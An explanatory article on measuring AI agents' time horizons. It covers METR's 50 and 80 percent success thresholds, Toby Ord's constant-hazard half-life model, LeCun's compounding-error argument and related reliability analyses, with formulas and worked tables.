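# Success-rate thresholds and constant-hazard models of AI agent failure on long tasks

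## March 2025: METR measures task length at 50 and 80 percent success

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to work through a task in many steps. An agent's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a chosen success rate, measured by the working time a skilled person needs for it. An agent with a 50 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds in about half of its attempts at one-hour tasks. The horizon is shorter at higher success rates. The same agent might have a horizon of 15 minutes at 80 percent and well under a minute at 99 percent, although METR, which created the measure, has never published a figure for 99 percent.

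METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the time horizon in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper addresses a weakness of benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare models. New models quickly reach the top of each benchmark, and scores on different benchmarks are hard to relate, so researchers had no common scale for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025. The paper uses human working time as that scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the resulting chart with helping to prompt calls for a slowdown of AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Senator Bernie Sanders.

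### Terms

The *human time* of a task, written t, is how long a skilled person takes to complete it. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia has a human time of about one minute, however fast an agent finds the answer.

The *success curve*, S(t), gives the probability that an agent completes a task that takes humans time t. If an agent passes 70 of 100 attempts at ten-minute tasks, S(10 minutes) is 0.7. S(t) averages over all tasks of that length, so the agent might pass each ten-minute task 70 percent of the time, or it might always pass 70 percent of the tasks and never pass the rest.

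A *success-rate threshold*, q, is the share of attempts at a given task length that must succeed for the agent to count as able to do tasks of that length. Someone who accepts one failure in five sets q at 80 percent. The *time horizon* at that threshold, Tq, is the task length, measured in human time, at which the success curve falls to q. If S(15 minutes) is 0.8, then T80 is 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian formally define the time horizon as the inverse of the success curve, which requires the curve to keep falling as tasks get longer, because otherwise several task lengths could match one threshold.

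Two more terms come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until something fails. A *survival curve* shows what share of a population has not yet failed at each moment. If 900 of 1,000 light bulbs still burn after a year, survival at one year is 0.9. The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next unit of time, given no failure so far. If 45 of those 900 bulbs burn out in the following month, the hazard rate for that month is 5 percent.

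Applying these terms to AI agents requires the extra assumption that the success curve can be treated as a survival curve, with human time in place of calendar time. METR's success curve compares separate tasks of different lengths, and nobody tracked when the agents went wrong within a long task. The philosopher Toby Ord made this assumption in May 2025, when he proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that the hazard rate stays constant. Kwa and colleagues had taken their curve from the statistics of educational testing.

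### How METR built the measurement

The study used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, from three collections:

- 97 tasks came from HCAST, a varied set of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours.
- 7 tasks came from RE-Bench, a set of open-ended problems in machine learning research, each rated at eight hours.
- 66 tasks were new. METR called them Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), and each is a single step that takes a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking from four file names the one most likely to contain a password.

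GPT-3 failed every HCAST and RE-Bench task, so measuring a trend back to 2019 required very short tasks that early models could sometimes complete. Among the longer tasks, a nine-minute one involves fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation. In a 56-minute task, the agent has to write a Python script that converts data from one format to another, inferring the conversion rules from examples. In an eight-hour task, the agent has to speed up a financial backtesting tool, aiming for a thirtyfold improvement. A program scores every task.

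METR then timed people on the tasks, collecting more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. The people who attempted the longer tasks were professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience. METR paid them bonuses for finishing and for finishing faster than others. The human time for each task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which a few very slow attempts distort less than they would an ordinary mean. For 21 of the HCAST tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves. For RE-Bench, METR instead fixed the time at eight hours and set the passing score at the average that people reached in seven to nine hours.

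Leaving out failed human attempts makes a task look shorter than it is, and on the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. Kwa and colleagues therefore suspect that they underestimated the longest human times, and so also the models' abilities. They also applied their method to the people themselves and got a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR paid for up to eight hours of work per task. They attribute this largely to their payment scheme, which gave people a reason to guess quickly or give up and move on to the next task.

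Each AI agent made about eight attempts at each task. An agent consisted of a model running inside a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. METR converted every outcome to a pass or a fail, even on tasks with graded scores.

In the last step, the researchers fitted a logistic regression for each agent, with the logarithm of human time as the only predictor. In the notation used here, the fitted success curve is

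S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^β)

Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve. It has two unknowns for each agent, T50 and β. T50 is the 50 percent time horizon. When t equals T50, the fraction in the bracket is 1 and S is one half. The slope, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Some tasks are close variants of one another, such as making a 3×3 crossword and a 5×5 crossword, so METR gave each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n.

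The method is a simplified form of item response theory, which test designers use to estimate a student's ability and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers. METR used the logarithm of human completion time as each task's difficulty instead of estimating difficulty from the agents' results, so it could express horizons in minutes rather than abstract ability points. One agent's horizon therefore also doesn't depend on which other agents METR tested.

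An agent's 50 or 80 percent horizon is the human completion time at which its fitted curve crosses that success rate. METR took both horizons from the same curve and did not separately test which tasks an agent completes 80 percent of the time, so the accuracy of its T80 depends on the assumed shape of the curve between 50 and 80 percent.

### First results

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released a month earlier, scored highest in March 2025, with a 50 percent time horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent time horizon of about 15 minutes. GPT-2, the oldest model in the study, had a 50 percent horizon of two seconds. Across all models in the study, 80 percent horizons were roughly one-fifth as long as 50 percent horizons.

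Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' 50 and 80 percent horizons had grown at almost the same pace since 2019, doubling every 212 and 213 days respectively. A later version of the paper added OpenAI's o3, with a 50 percent horizon of about 110 minutes, and revised the doubling times to 207 and 204 days. In that version, the 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizons. The best models have since far exceeded these horizons.

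The researchers trusted the growth rate more than any single model's horizon. All the agents attempted the same tasks, so if those tasks happened to be unusually easy, every horizon would lengthen together and the doubling time would stay about the same.

Human time predicts the models' success well overall, with its logarithm accounting for about 80 percent of the variation in their average success rates. The log-logistic curve fits less well in places. Success drops abruptly between the SWAA tasks of under a minute and the HCAST tasks of over a minute, which a smooth curve cannot reproduce. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's later suite of 228 tasks and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, tasks hardly get more difficult for AI systems as they get longer. Outside that range, difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time, as METR assumed.

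Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes lies in the middle of this flat stretch. Where a success curve is nearly flat, a small change in the success rate moves the crossing point a long way, so the 15 minutes deserve less confidence than the 59. One possible cause of the flatness is the way METR timed short tasks. When its staff reviewed recordings of 50 human attempts, they saw that people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time on 5- to 15-minute tasks reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Human time in this range may say as much about the instructions as about the work. (Analyses from 2026 also change the 80 percent horizon for a separate reason, the spread in difficulty among tasks of equal length.)

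### The ratio between horizons

The gap between T50 and T80 follows directly from the slope of the fitted curve. The derivation is easiest with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. For the log-logistic curve,

S(t) / (1 − S(t)) = (T50/t)^β

At the horizon for threshold q, the success rate is q and the human time is Tq. Substituting these and solving for Tq gives

Tq / T50 = ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β)

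When β = 1, T80 is a quarter of T50, because 80 percent success means odds of 4 to 1. Similarly, T99 is 1/99 of T50, because 99 percent success means odds of 99 to 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes close to this case, since its T50 of 59 minutes is almost four times its T80 of 15 minutes.

The curve is typically flatter for the models as a group. METR's July 2025 follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, reports an average slope of roughly 0.6 on the original task suite. This slope has to be converted before it can be used in the formula above, because METR's coefficient is the change in log odds each time the task length doubles, whereas β in the log-logistic curve multiplies the natural logarithm of task length. Dividing METR's coefficient by ln 2, or about 0.693, gives β, so a coefficient of 0.6 per doubling corresponds to a β of about 0.87.

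METR's papers use β for the slope and don't always state the base of the logarithm, but a remark in the July post shows that it is 2. There, METR equates a coefficient of 0.25 with odds of failure that grow 1.28-fold each time task length doubles. A base-2 logarithm gives this factor, since e^0.25 is 1.28, whereas a natural logarithm would give 2^0.25, which is 1.19. Nguyen and Fithian also use a base-2 logarithm when they write METR's regression.

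When β is 0.87, T80 is about one fifth of T50, which matches the overall gap METR reported, and T99 is about 1/200 of T50. The table applies the rule to an agent whose 50 percent horizon is one hour.

| Threshold | Odds of success | Horizon if β = 1 | Horizon if β = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 to 1 | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 80 percent | 4 to 1 | 15 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 90 percent | 9 to 1 | 6.7 minutes | 4.7 minutes |
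| 95 percent | 19 to 1 | 3.2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 99 percent | 99 to 1 | 36 seconds | 18 seconds |

Putting 0.6 into the formula as β mixes up the conventions. The result would be a T80 that is a tenth of T50 and a T99 that is about 1/2,100 of it, so T80 comes out too low by a factor of two and T99 by a factor of ten.

The ratio of T80 to T50 also depends heavily on how well human time predicts success. In its July follow-up, METR treated a coefficient below 0.25 per doubling of human time as too weak for a time horizon to mean much, and left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half of the models fell below that value. At 0.25, T80 would be about 1/47 of T50.

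If every model had the same slope, T80 would be a fixed fraction of T50, and the two horizons would double at the same pace. METR fitted a separate slope for each model, so the nearly equal doubling times of 212 and 213 days were not guaranteed. They indicate that the fitted slopes did not become systematically steeper or flatter between 2019 and 2025. METR also found directly that the slope on its own suite was consistent across models of different ability. The similar doubling times are therefore weak evidence about reliability at very high success rates, where the data hardly constrain the curve.

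### Why METR leads with 50 percent and publishes no 99 percent horizon

METR chose the 50 percent threshold mostly for practical reasons. Kwa and colleagues explain that establishing a horizon of about t at a given success rate requires many tasks that take humans time t and that the agent completes at about that rate. Such tasks existed for the 50 percent horizons of early 2025. The regression also estimates the 50 percent point directly, whereas horizons at other thresholds depend on the slope too. The researchers thought 50 percent reliability was high enough to matter, because they could not rule out that a system able to do month-long tasks at that rate would transform society.

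METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it posts its current measurements, gives the fullest case against higher thresholds. Measuring a 99 percent horizon would take many more tasks. By a rough calculation, estimating a success rate near 99 percent to within one percentage point takes about 380 independent attempts at a single task length, and eight runs of the same task are not independent. The entire March 2025 suite had 170 tasks, ranging in length from one second to 30 hours.

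The tasks would also have to be very short. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of an hour, the log-logistic curve puts T99 at roughly 18 to 36 seconds. METR's suite had few tasks of that length, since SWAA concentrates on tasks of 2 to 15 seconds and HCAST mainly has tasks of more than four minutes. Timing people on such short tasks is also awkward, because METR's usual setup adds seconds to tens of seconds of overhead to every attempt. METR had to build a separate web application to time the SWAA tasks.

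Broken tasks also shorten the measured horizons, especially at high success thresholds. Even a perfect agent fails a task if the scoring program contains an error or the instructions leave out something essential. Suppose that one task in 200 is broken at every length, that β is 1, and that horizons are read directly from the observed success rates. T50 is then about 1 percent too short, T80 is about 2.5 percent too short, and T99 is half its true value. If one task in 100 is broken, no agent can exceed 99 percent at any length, so the 99 percent horizon can't be measured. At thresholds this high, a researcher would largely be measuring the quality of the test, which is why Kwa and colleagues ask for very large datasets with almost no labeling errors for measuring horizons at 95 or 98 percent.

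METR nevertheless expects the true horizon at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50 and 80 percent are so alike. That is a reasonable guess about the pace of growth, but it gives no independent information on how long the 99 percent horizon is today. The ratios of 1/99 and 1/200 are extrapolations from a curve that METR fitted mostly to much lower success rates.

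### What a time horizon does not mean

METR describes the time horizon as a measure of task difficulty, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can run on its own for two hours. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Combining separate small tasks does not make a longer one. A thousand separate one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. The long tasks METR has in mind resemble debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

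Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes, completed some tasks that take people more than four hours and failed some much shorter than its horizon. The horizon is therefore not the longest task an agent can do, although descriptions of the measure sometimes put it that way. A summary in *METR Time Horizons*, a page by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, says that a model's duration depends on the longest task it can complete, but then describes the actual method correctly.

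METR's figures apply to the kinds of tasks in its suite. In July 2025, METR estimated horizons for other kinds of work. Agents' horizons for operating a computer through its visual interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks, but were growing at similar rates.

An eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can take over every job with an eight-hour day, because the people METR timed had little background on each task, like a new hire or an outside contractor. Someone who already knows the project can be far quicker. Kwa and colleagues checked this on a few real issues from one of METR's code repositories. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes, and contractors were 5 to 18 times slower across the issues compared. The agents' success rates roughly matched what the contractors' times would predict but were lower than the maintainers'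 times would suggest.

Most jobs also include work that is messier than a test task. The researchers rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a changing environment or mistakes that cannot be undone. Each additional feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length. The tasks had an average of 3.2 of the 16 features, and none had more than 8. The researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

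## May 2025: Toby Ord's constant-hazard model

METR's log-logistic curve describes how success falls as tasks get longer but does not explain why. Two months after METR published its measurements, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford's Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed an explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He starts by asking what a time horizon could mean. An agent might manage an eight-hour task but not a 16-hour task, even though the longer task looks like two eight-hour tasks in a row.

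Ord proposes that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long it would take a human. The agent therefore has more chances to fail on a longer task. Survival analysis calls this a constant hazard rate.

### From a chain of steps to an exponential curve

Suppose that a task consists of N steps. The agent completes each step with probability p, regardless of how the earlier steps went, and a failure at any step ruins the whole task. The agent then completes the task with probability p multiplied by itself N times, or p^N. If each step takes a person time d, a task with human time t has t/d steps, so

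S(t) = p^(t/d)

This is an exponential curve, because t appears only in the exponent. Setting λ = −ln(p)/d turns it into the form that survival analysts use:

S(t) = e^(−λt)

Here λ is the hazard rate. For example, an agent that completes 94.4 percent of five-minute steps has a 50 percent chance of completing all 12 steps of a one-hour task and a 25 percent chance of completing all 24 steps of a two-hour task.

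Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so Ord also gives a version of the model without a fixed step size. It assumes only that the chance of completing a stretch of work equals the product of the chances of completing its parts, however one divides it. If S(t) is the chance of completing a stretch of length t, then S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b) for any lengths a and b.

Only exponential curves satisfy this rule. If the agent completes one-hour tasks with probability c, it must complete n-hour tasks with probability c^n and half-hour tasks with probability √c, since two half-hours make an hour. The same reasoning fixes the success rate at every fraction of an hour, and because the curve never rises, it must also match the exponential between those points.

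Ord's example is a 60-minute task that can also be treated as six 10-minute tasks, or as a 20-minute task plus forty 1-minute tasks. If the agent has a 50 percent chance of completing the whole task, it has an 89.1 percent chance of completing each 10-minute part, 79.4 percent for the 20-minute part and 98.9 percent for each 1-minute part. In both divisions, the probabilities for the parts multiply to 50 percent.

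Ord's rule makes the strong assumption that a task's difficulty depends only on its length. Under this rule, solving a thousand separate one-hour math problems without an error is exactly as hard as completing a single connected thousand-hour project, although METR does not count such a set of problems as a long task.

### Why the 50 percent horizon becomes a half-life

Radioactive decay follows the same curve. An atom of a given isotope has the same chance of decaying in the next second however long it has already existed, and the isotope's half-life is the time in which half of a sample decays. If an agent's hazard rate is constant, its T50 is a half-life too, and the success curve becomes

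S(t) = 0.5^(t/T50)

The hazard rate is then ln(2)/T50. For an agent with a half-life of 60 minutes, it is about 1.15 percent per minute.

These minutes measure how long the work would take a human. If the agent does an hour of human work in ten minutes, it has gone through one half-life, not a sixth of one. A faster computer would shorten the run without changing the agent's chance of success.

The exponential is also the only continuous survival curve that is memoryless, meaning that the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task does not depend on how much the agent has already completed. If an agent with a 60-minute half-life has completed the first three hours of a four-hour task without a fatal mistake, it has a 50 percent chance of finishing, the same as if it were just starting a one-hour task.

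Ord remarks that this would be surprising in a system that reasons. Three hours into a programming task, an agent has learned how the code works, which should make it less likely to fail in the last hour. But it has also built on its own earlier work, which may contain unnoticed mistakes, and this should increase the risk of failure. The hazard rate can be constant only if such effects are negligible or cancel out.

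The half-life also explains why agents can fail at long tasks even when no single part is too hard for them. Ord imagines an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance of completing Tuesday's, which is no harder. Its chance of completing both is only 25 percent, so the two-day task is beyond its 50 percent horizon.

### Horizons at higher success rates

Because the curve has only one unknown, T50 determines the horizon at every other threshold. At the horizon for threshold q, the success rate is q, so

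q = 0.5^(Tq/T50)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

Tq / T50 = ln(q) / ln(0.5)

The ratio of T80 to T50 is 0.322. An agent with an 80 percent chance of completing each of three equal stretches of work has a 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 chance of completing all three, so T50 is about three times T80. The table gives the exact ratios next to the rounded ones Ord published, and applies them to an agent with a half-life of one hour.

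| Threshold | ln(q)/ln(0.5) | Ord's rounding | Horizon if T50 is 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 0.322 | 1/3 | 19 minutes |
| 90 percent | 0.152 | 1/7 | 9 minutes |
| 99 percent | 0.0145 | 1/70 | 52 seconds |
| 99.9 percent | 0.00144 | 1/700 | 5 seconds |

Some copies of the paper mistakenly print 1/70 for 99.9 percent as well. The exact value is 1/693, and the version published by the research organization Forethought has 1/700.

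From 99 percent upward, each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten. When failures are rare, the chance of failing is nearly proportional to the length of the task, so reducing that chance to a tenth requires a task about a tenth as long.

At high success rates, the log-logistic curve gives shorter horizons than Ord's constant-hazard model. For the same one-hour T50, it puts T99 at 18 to 36 seconds, depending on the slope, compared with 52 seconds under Ord's model.

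### One agent on longer tasks

On tasks longer than T50, the constant-hazard model gives the lower success rates of the two models. Under it, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 60-minute half-life succeeds on half of one-hour tasks. Its success rate is 0.5² = 25 percent at two hours, 0.25² = 6.25 percent at four hours and 0.0625² = 0.39 percent, or 1 in 256, at eight hours. The next table compares these rates with a log-logistic curve that has the same T50 and a slope β of 1.

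| Human time | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84 percent | 80 percent |
| 30 minutes | 71 percent | 67 percent |
| 1 hour | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 2 hours | 25 percent | 33 percent |
| 4 hours | 6.25 percent | 20 percent |
| 8 hours | 0.39 percent | 11 percent |

For tasks of up to an hour, the two curves differ by at most about five percentage points, which is hard to detect with a test suite of 170 tasks. At eight hours, the log-logistic rate is almost 30 times the constant-hazard rate. Long tasks are therefore useful for testing which curve fits better.

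The squaring rule also works in reverse, so when an agent's half-life doubles, its success rate on a task of fixed length rises to the square root of its previous value. If the half-life doubles every seven months, an agent that starts with a 0.39 percent success rate on eight-hour tasks reaches 6.25 percent after seven months, 25 percent after 14 months and 50 percent after 21 months. Progress then looks slower, as the next three doublings raise the rate to 71, 84 and 92 percent.

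### Ord's waiting times

This slow approach to full reliability led Ord to ask how long a high-threshold horizon takes to reach the current T50. If T50 is eight hours today, T80 is about a third of that, so it must roughly triple to reach eight hours.

The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of T50/Tq. METR had measured a doubling time of seven months since 2019, so multiplying the number of doublings by seven gives the time in months. For a 99 percent success rate, the horizon has to grow 69-fold, which takes about 6.1 doublings, or about 43 months.

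| Threshold | Growth needed | Doublings | Months | Ord's rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 percent | 3.1-fold | 1.6 | 11 | 1 year |
| 90 percent | 6.6-fold | 2.7 | 19 | 2 years |
| 99 percent | 69-fold | 6.1 | 43 | 4 years |
| 99.9 percent | 693-fold | 9.4 | 66 | 6 years |

Each additional nine of reliability takes another 3.3 doublings, or about two years. These delays do not depend on task length. T99 reaches one hour about four years after T50 does, and the gap is also about four years for one month.

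Ord also calculated the wait for an 80 percent success rate without his model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's measured T80 was a quarter of its T50, so T80 would have to double twice to reach that T50. At seven months per doubling, that takes 14 months, close to the model's 11. Nobody had measured a horizon at 99 or 99.9 percent, so the waits of four and six years depend entirely on the assumed curve and on these horizons also doubling every seven months. A shorter doubling time would shorten every wait in proportion, and Kwa and colleagues suspected that growth had sped up since 2024.

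The constant-hazard model gives a reason to expect equal doubling times. All horizons are fixed multiples of 1/λ, so halving the hazard rate λ doubles every horizon. Under this model, METR's nearly identical doubling times for T50 and T80 mean that developers had been halving their agents' hazard rate about every seven months.

In the Forethought version, Ord goes further and writes that, for any survival curve, if the hazard rate falls by some factor throughout, every horizon grows by the same factor. That is true for a constant hazard but not in general. For example, halving the hazard rate at every point of a log-logistic curve with β = 1 triples T50 but increases T80 only 2.25-fold. Equal growth at all thresholds shows that the success curve is stretching along the time axis, which is the same as dividing the hazard rate by the stretch factor only if the hazard is constant. METR's doubling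 times are therefore compatible with Ord's model but do not favor it over a log-logistic curve with a stable slope.

### How well the model fits

Ord took METR's plots of success rate against task length for six agents and drew an exponential curve over each. The plots have a logarithmic time axis, on which an exponential curve has an S shape much like that of the log-logistic. He judged by eye that the exponential fit better than the log-logistic for some agents, worse for others, and about equally well overall. He gave no numerical measure of fit.

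Ord considered the fits about equal, so he preferred the simpler curve, the exponential, which has one free parameter per agent while the log-logistic has two. He also thought the exponential much more plausible before seeing any data, because every other survival curve assumes some systematic change in the hazard rate. With β = 1, for example, the log-logistic hazard rate at T50 is half its initial value.

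Simplicity is a good reason to choose one curve over another only if both fit the data equally well. Statisticians check this by computing how probable the observed results are under each curve and subtracting a penalty for each extra parameter. Ord did not do this calculation. METR had taken the log-logistic curve from educational testing, so its choice did not depend on any view about how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task.

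Ord's only numerical check of his model was the ratio of T80 to T50. The model gives 0.322, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio was about 0.25. For that agent, the model predicts a T80 of 19 minutes, and METR reported 15. Ord considered the difference within the margin of error, which is reasonable for a single agent.

There is little data behind any one agent's curve. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the measure, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no successes on tasks of two to four hours, a range with only six samples. If each sample were a single attempt at a task of just under three hours, six straight failures would not be surprising under either model, since their probability would be about 40 percent under the constant-hazard model and about 17 percent under a log-logistic curve with β = 1.

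The discrepancy in the ratio is harder to dismiss across many agents. Kwa and colleagues found a four- to sixfold gap between the two horizons, which gives ratios of 0.17 to 0.25, below 0.322. To reach 0.322, the average coefficient per doubling of task length would have to be about 0.85, but METR reported 0.6. Agents' success rates seem to fall more gradually with task length than they would under a constant hazard.

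This evidence is weakened by the possibility that an unusual set of tasks could push every agent's ratio in the same direction. It is also weakened because METR's T80 comes from the log-logistic fit, so the comparison is between two fitted curves rather than between a curve and raw success rates.

Kwa and colleagues report average success rates on RE-Bench, the set of seven eight-hour machine learning research problems, and these rates allow a more direct check. OpenAI's o1 had a 50 percent horizon of 39 minutes, so eight hours is about 12 of its half-lives. Its success rate on these tasks would be about 1 in 5,000 under a constant hazard and about 8 percent under a log-logistic curve with β = 1. The observed rate was 7 percent. The newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a horizon of 29 minutes, succeeded 11 percent of the time, whereas a constant hazard would give about 1 in 100,000.

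Fitting the exponential directly to all the data would give somewhat different half-lives, but o1 would need a half-life of about two hours, three times its measured T50, to reach a 7 percent success rate at eight hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet deviates less from the constant-hazard model. Its 4 percent success rate lies between the constant-hazard prediction of 0.4 percent and the log-logistic prediction of 11 percent.

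These results count against a single constant hazard rate for all tasks, but each task could still have its own constant rate. With seven tasks and about eight attempts at each, a 7 percent success rate is only about four successes in about 56 attempts, and one or two unusually easy tasks could account for all of them. Ord anticipated this in a footnote, noting that averaging over tasks with different constant hazard rates produces a curve whose hazard appears to decline.

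### What a good fit would imply about causes

Ord took the fit as indirect evidence of how agents fail. He inferred that long tasks consist of a sequence of many subtasks and that an agent has to get every one right. He also inferred that the agents of early 2025 were poor at recovering from mistakes, since an agent that could repair a failed subtask would not fail the whole task because of it.

The inference about recovery does not follow from the shape of the curve, because the hazard rate includes only failures that the agent never repairs. An agent with a rate of 1.15 percent per minute could make a serious mistake in 1.15 percent of minutes and never recover, or it could make such mistakes in 11.5 percent of minutes and repair nine out of ten. In both cases, the success curve is exponential with a half-life of 60 minutes.

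An exponential curve can arise even without random mistakes. Suppose an agent can't overcome certain obstacles, such as a file format it can't read, and these are scattered through tasks at a constant average rate per hour. The agent fails any task that contains at least one of them. The share of tasks without an obstacle then falls exponentially with length, even though the agent would get the same result every time it repeated a given task. This agent needs new skills, whereas an agent that makes random mistakes needs to check its work more carefully.

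Differences in difficulty among tasks can also hide a changing hazard rate. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the success curve across tasks can be exponential even when the hazard rate rises within each task.

METR's own tasks fit Ord's model only partly. Kwa and colleagues note that very few of the tasks penalize single mistakes, apart from submitting an answer too early. If a program fails to run, the agent can usually read the error message and try again. A model in which failing any one step means failing the whole task therefore does not obviously describe these tasks, unless agents often fail to notice or fix their errors.

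Older agents often failed to fix their mistakes. The researchers read a random sample of 31 failed runs by a November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, and assigned each failure to one category.

| Reason for failure | GPT-4 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating failed actions | 12 | 2 |
| Abandoning the task too early | 8 | 16 |
| Incorrect reasoning at a crucial step | 6 | 7 |
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
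| Other | 1 | 1 |

GPT-4's most common failure matches Ord's description of poor recovery. In one run the researchers describe, GPT-4 Turbo put a backslash in the wrong place in a Python file and tried many times to fix the resulting error before giving up. Newer models did better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, botched several attempts to insert code into a file, then succeeded by rewriting the whole file from scratch.

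Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task or submitting an answer without checking it. In Ord's derivation, an agent fails through a random, fatal slip at one of many steps. Submitting an answer before reading all the relevant code doesn't fit that description, nor does starting with a plan that could never have worked. Only incorrect reasoning at a crucial step closely resembles such a slip, and it accounts for about a fifth of each model's failures. The samples are small, and o1 failed on harder tasks than GPT-4 did, so the change between the two columns may partly reflect the tasks.

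### The tests Ord asked for

Ord called his results "merely suggestive" and asked for three kinds of further work. He wanted a formal statistical comparison of the exponential and log-logistic curves on METR's data. He also wanted to know whether people's success rates really decline differently from agents', because people's rates in METR's data seemed to fall more slowly than a constant hazard implies, and whether the pattern held on other sets of tasks.

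Holmes and Schmitt (2026) took up the last of these in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*. Project Euler is a website that publishes math problems requiring some programming and records how long its users take to solve them. They used 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 of its problems, and took the geometric mean of the five fastest human solution times as each problem's human time. If the success rate falls exponentially as human time increases, its logarithm should fall in a straight line.

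After grouping the data into bins, they found a median R² of 0.92 across the 22 AI systems with the best coverage, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. They describe this as moderate support. Grouping tends to raise R² because it averages away much of the variation among individual problems. They also fitted METR's logistic curve and faced the same trade-off as Ord. The curve's second parameter lets it take more shapes, but that parameter must also be estimated from few data.

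Holmes and Schmitt's result extends the pattern to another kind of task but gives little support to Ord's explanation. They point out that solving a Project Euler problem often depends on finding one correct mathematical simplification rather than on completing a long derivation without errors. A roughly exponential decline in success on such problems suggests that the curve can appear even when a task is not well described as a chain of subtasks.

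Ord claimed only that agents' failure rate seemed roughly constant and that the data did not yet justify a more complicated assumption. His original essay used the constant rate as a "theoretical baseline from which to measure empirical deviations". If an agent's hazard rate turned out to rise or fall during a task, Ord wrote, the deviation might give hints about what the agent was doing wrong or right. In February 2026, when he abandoned the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he described it as having been his default, or null hypothesis.

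## September 2025 to October 2026: experiments that count errors step by step

Ord inferred a constant failure rate from how often agents pass whole tasks. Researchers can test the idea more directly by giving a language model a long series of easy steps and checking each one, or by lengthening one simple task until the model fails. Researchers have published experiments of both kinds since September 2025, and in most, the failure rate rose with length.

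### LeCun's compounding-error argument

The worry that small errors compound over a long output is older than METR's chart. In 2023 Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University and Meta, used it to argue that language models cannot become reliable. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

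P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

*Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on LeCun's July 2023 talk at MIT, records the formula. LeCun (2024) repeated it in slides for a Harvard talk and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

If one token in 1,000 is wrong, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 90 percent of the time, one of 1,000 tokens 37 percent, and one of 5,000 tokens less than 1 percent. Training can reduce the per-token error rate e, but for any fixed e above zero, a long enough answer almost certainly fails. The calculation is the same as Ord's, with tokens in place of stretches of human time.

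The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every token carries the same risk, and that an answer never recovers once it has gone wrong. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes a version of the slide that includes the words "assuming independence of errors". According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

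Independence matters because when errors cluster in some runs, more of the other runs contain none. If every run has an error rate of 1 percent per step, 37 percent of 100-step runs contain no error. If half of the runs have a rate of 2 percent and the other half have a rate of zero, the average rate is the same, but 57 percent of runs contain no error.

The assumption that a model never recovers from an error drew the most criticism. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* includes the objection that a model is often more likely to reach the right answer when it writes out its reasoning first, so extra tokens can reduce the risk of error. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts LeCun's algebra but treats whether his argument applies to real systems as an empirical question. It does not apply if a formula that allows for recovery fits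 those systems better.

### How step accuracy determines task length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used LeCun's assumptions to make a more optimistic point. If a model completes each step with probability p and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete at a success rate of s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

This is Ord's rule for horizons, with length counted in steps instead of human minutes. The table shows the results for four levels of step accuracy.

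| Step accuracy | Steps at 50 percent success | Steps at 80 percent success |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 6.6 | 2.1 |
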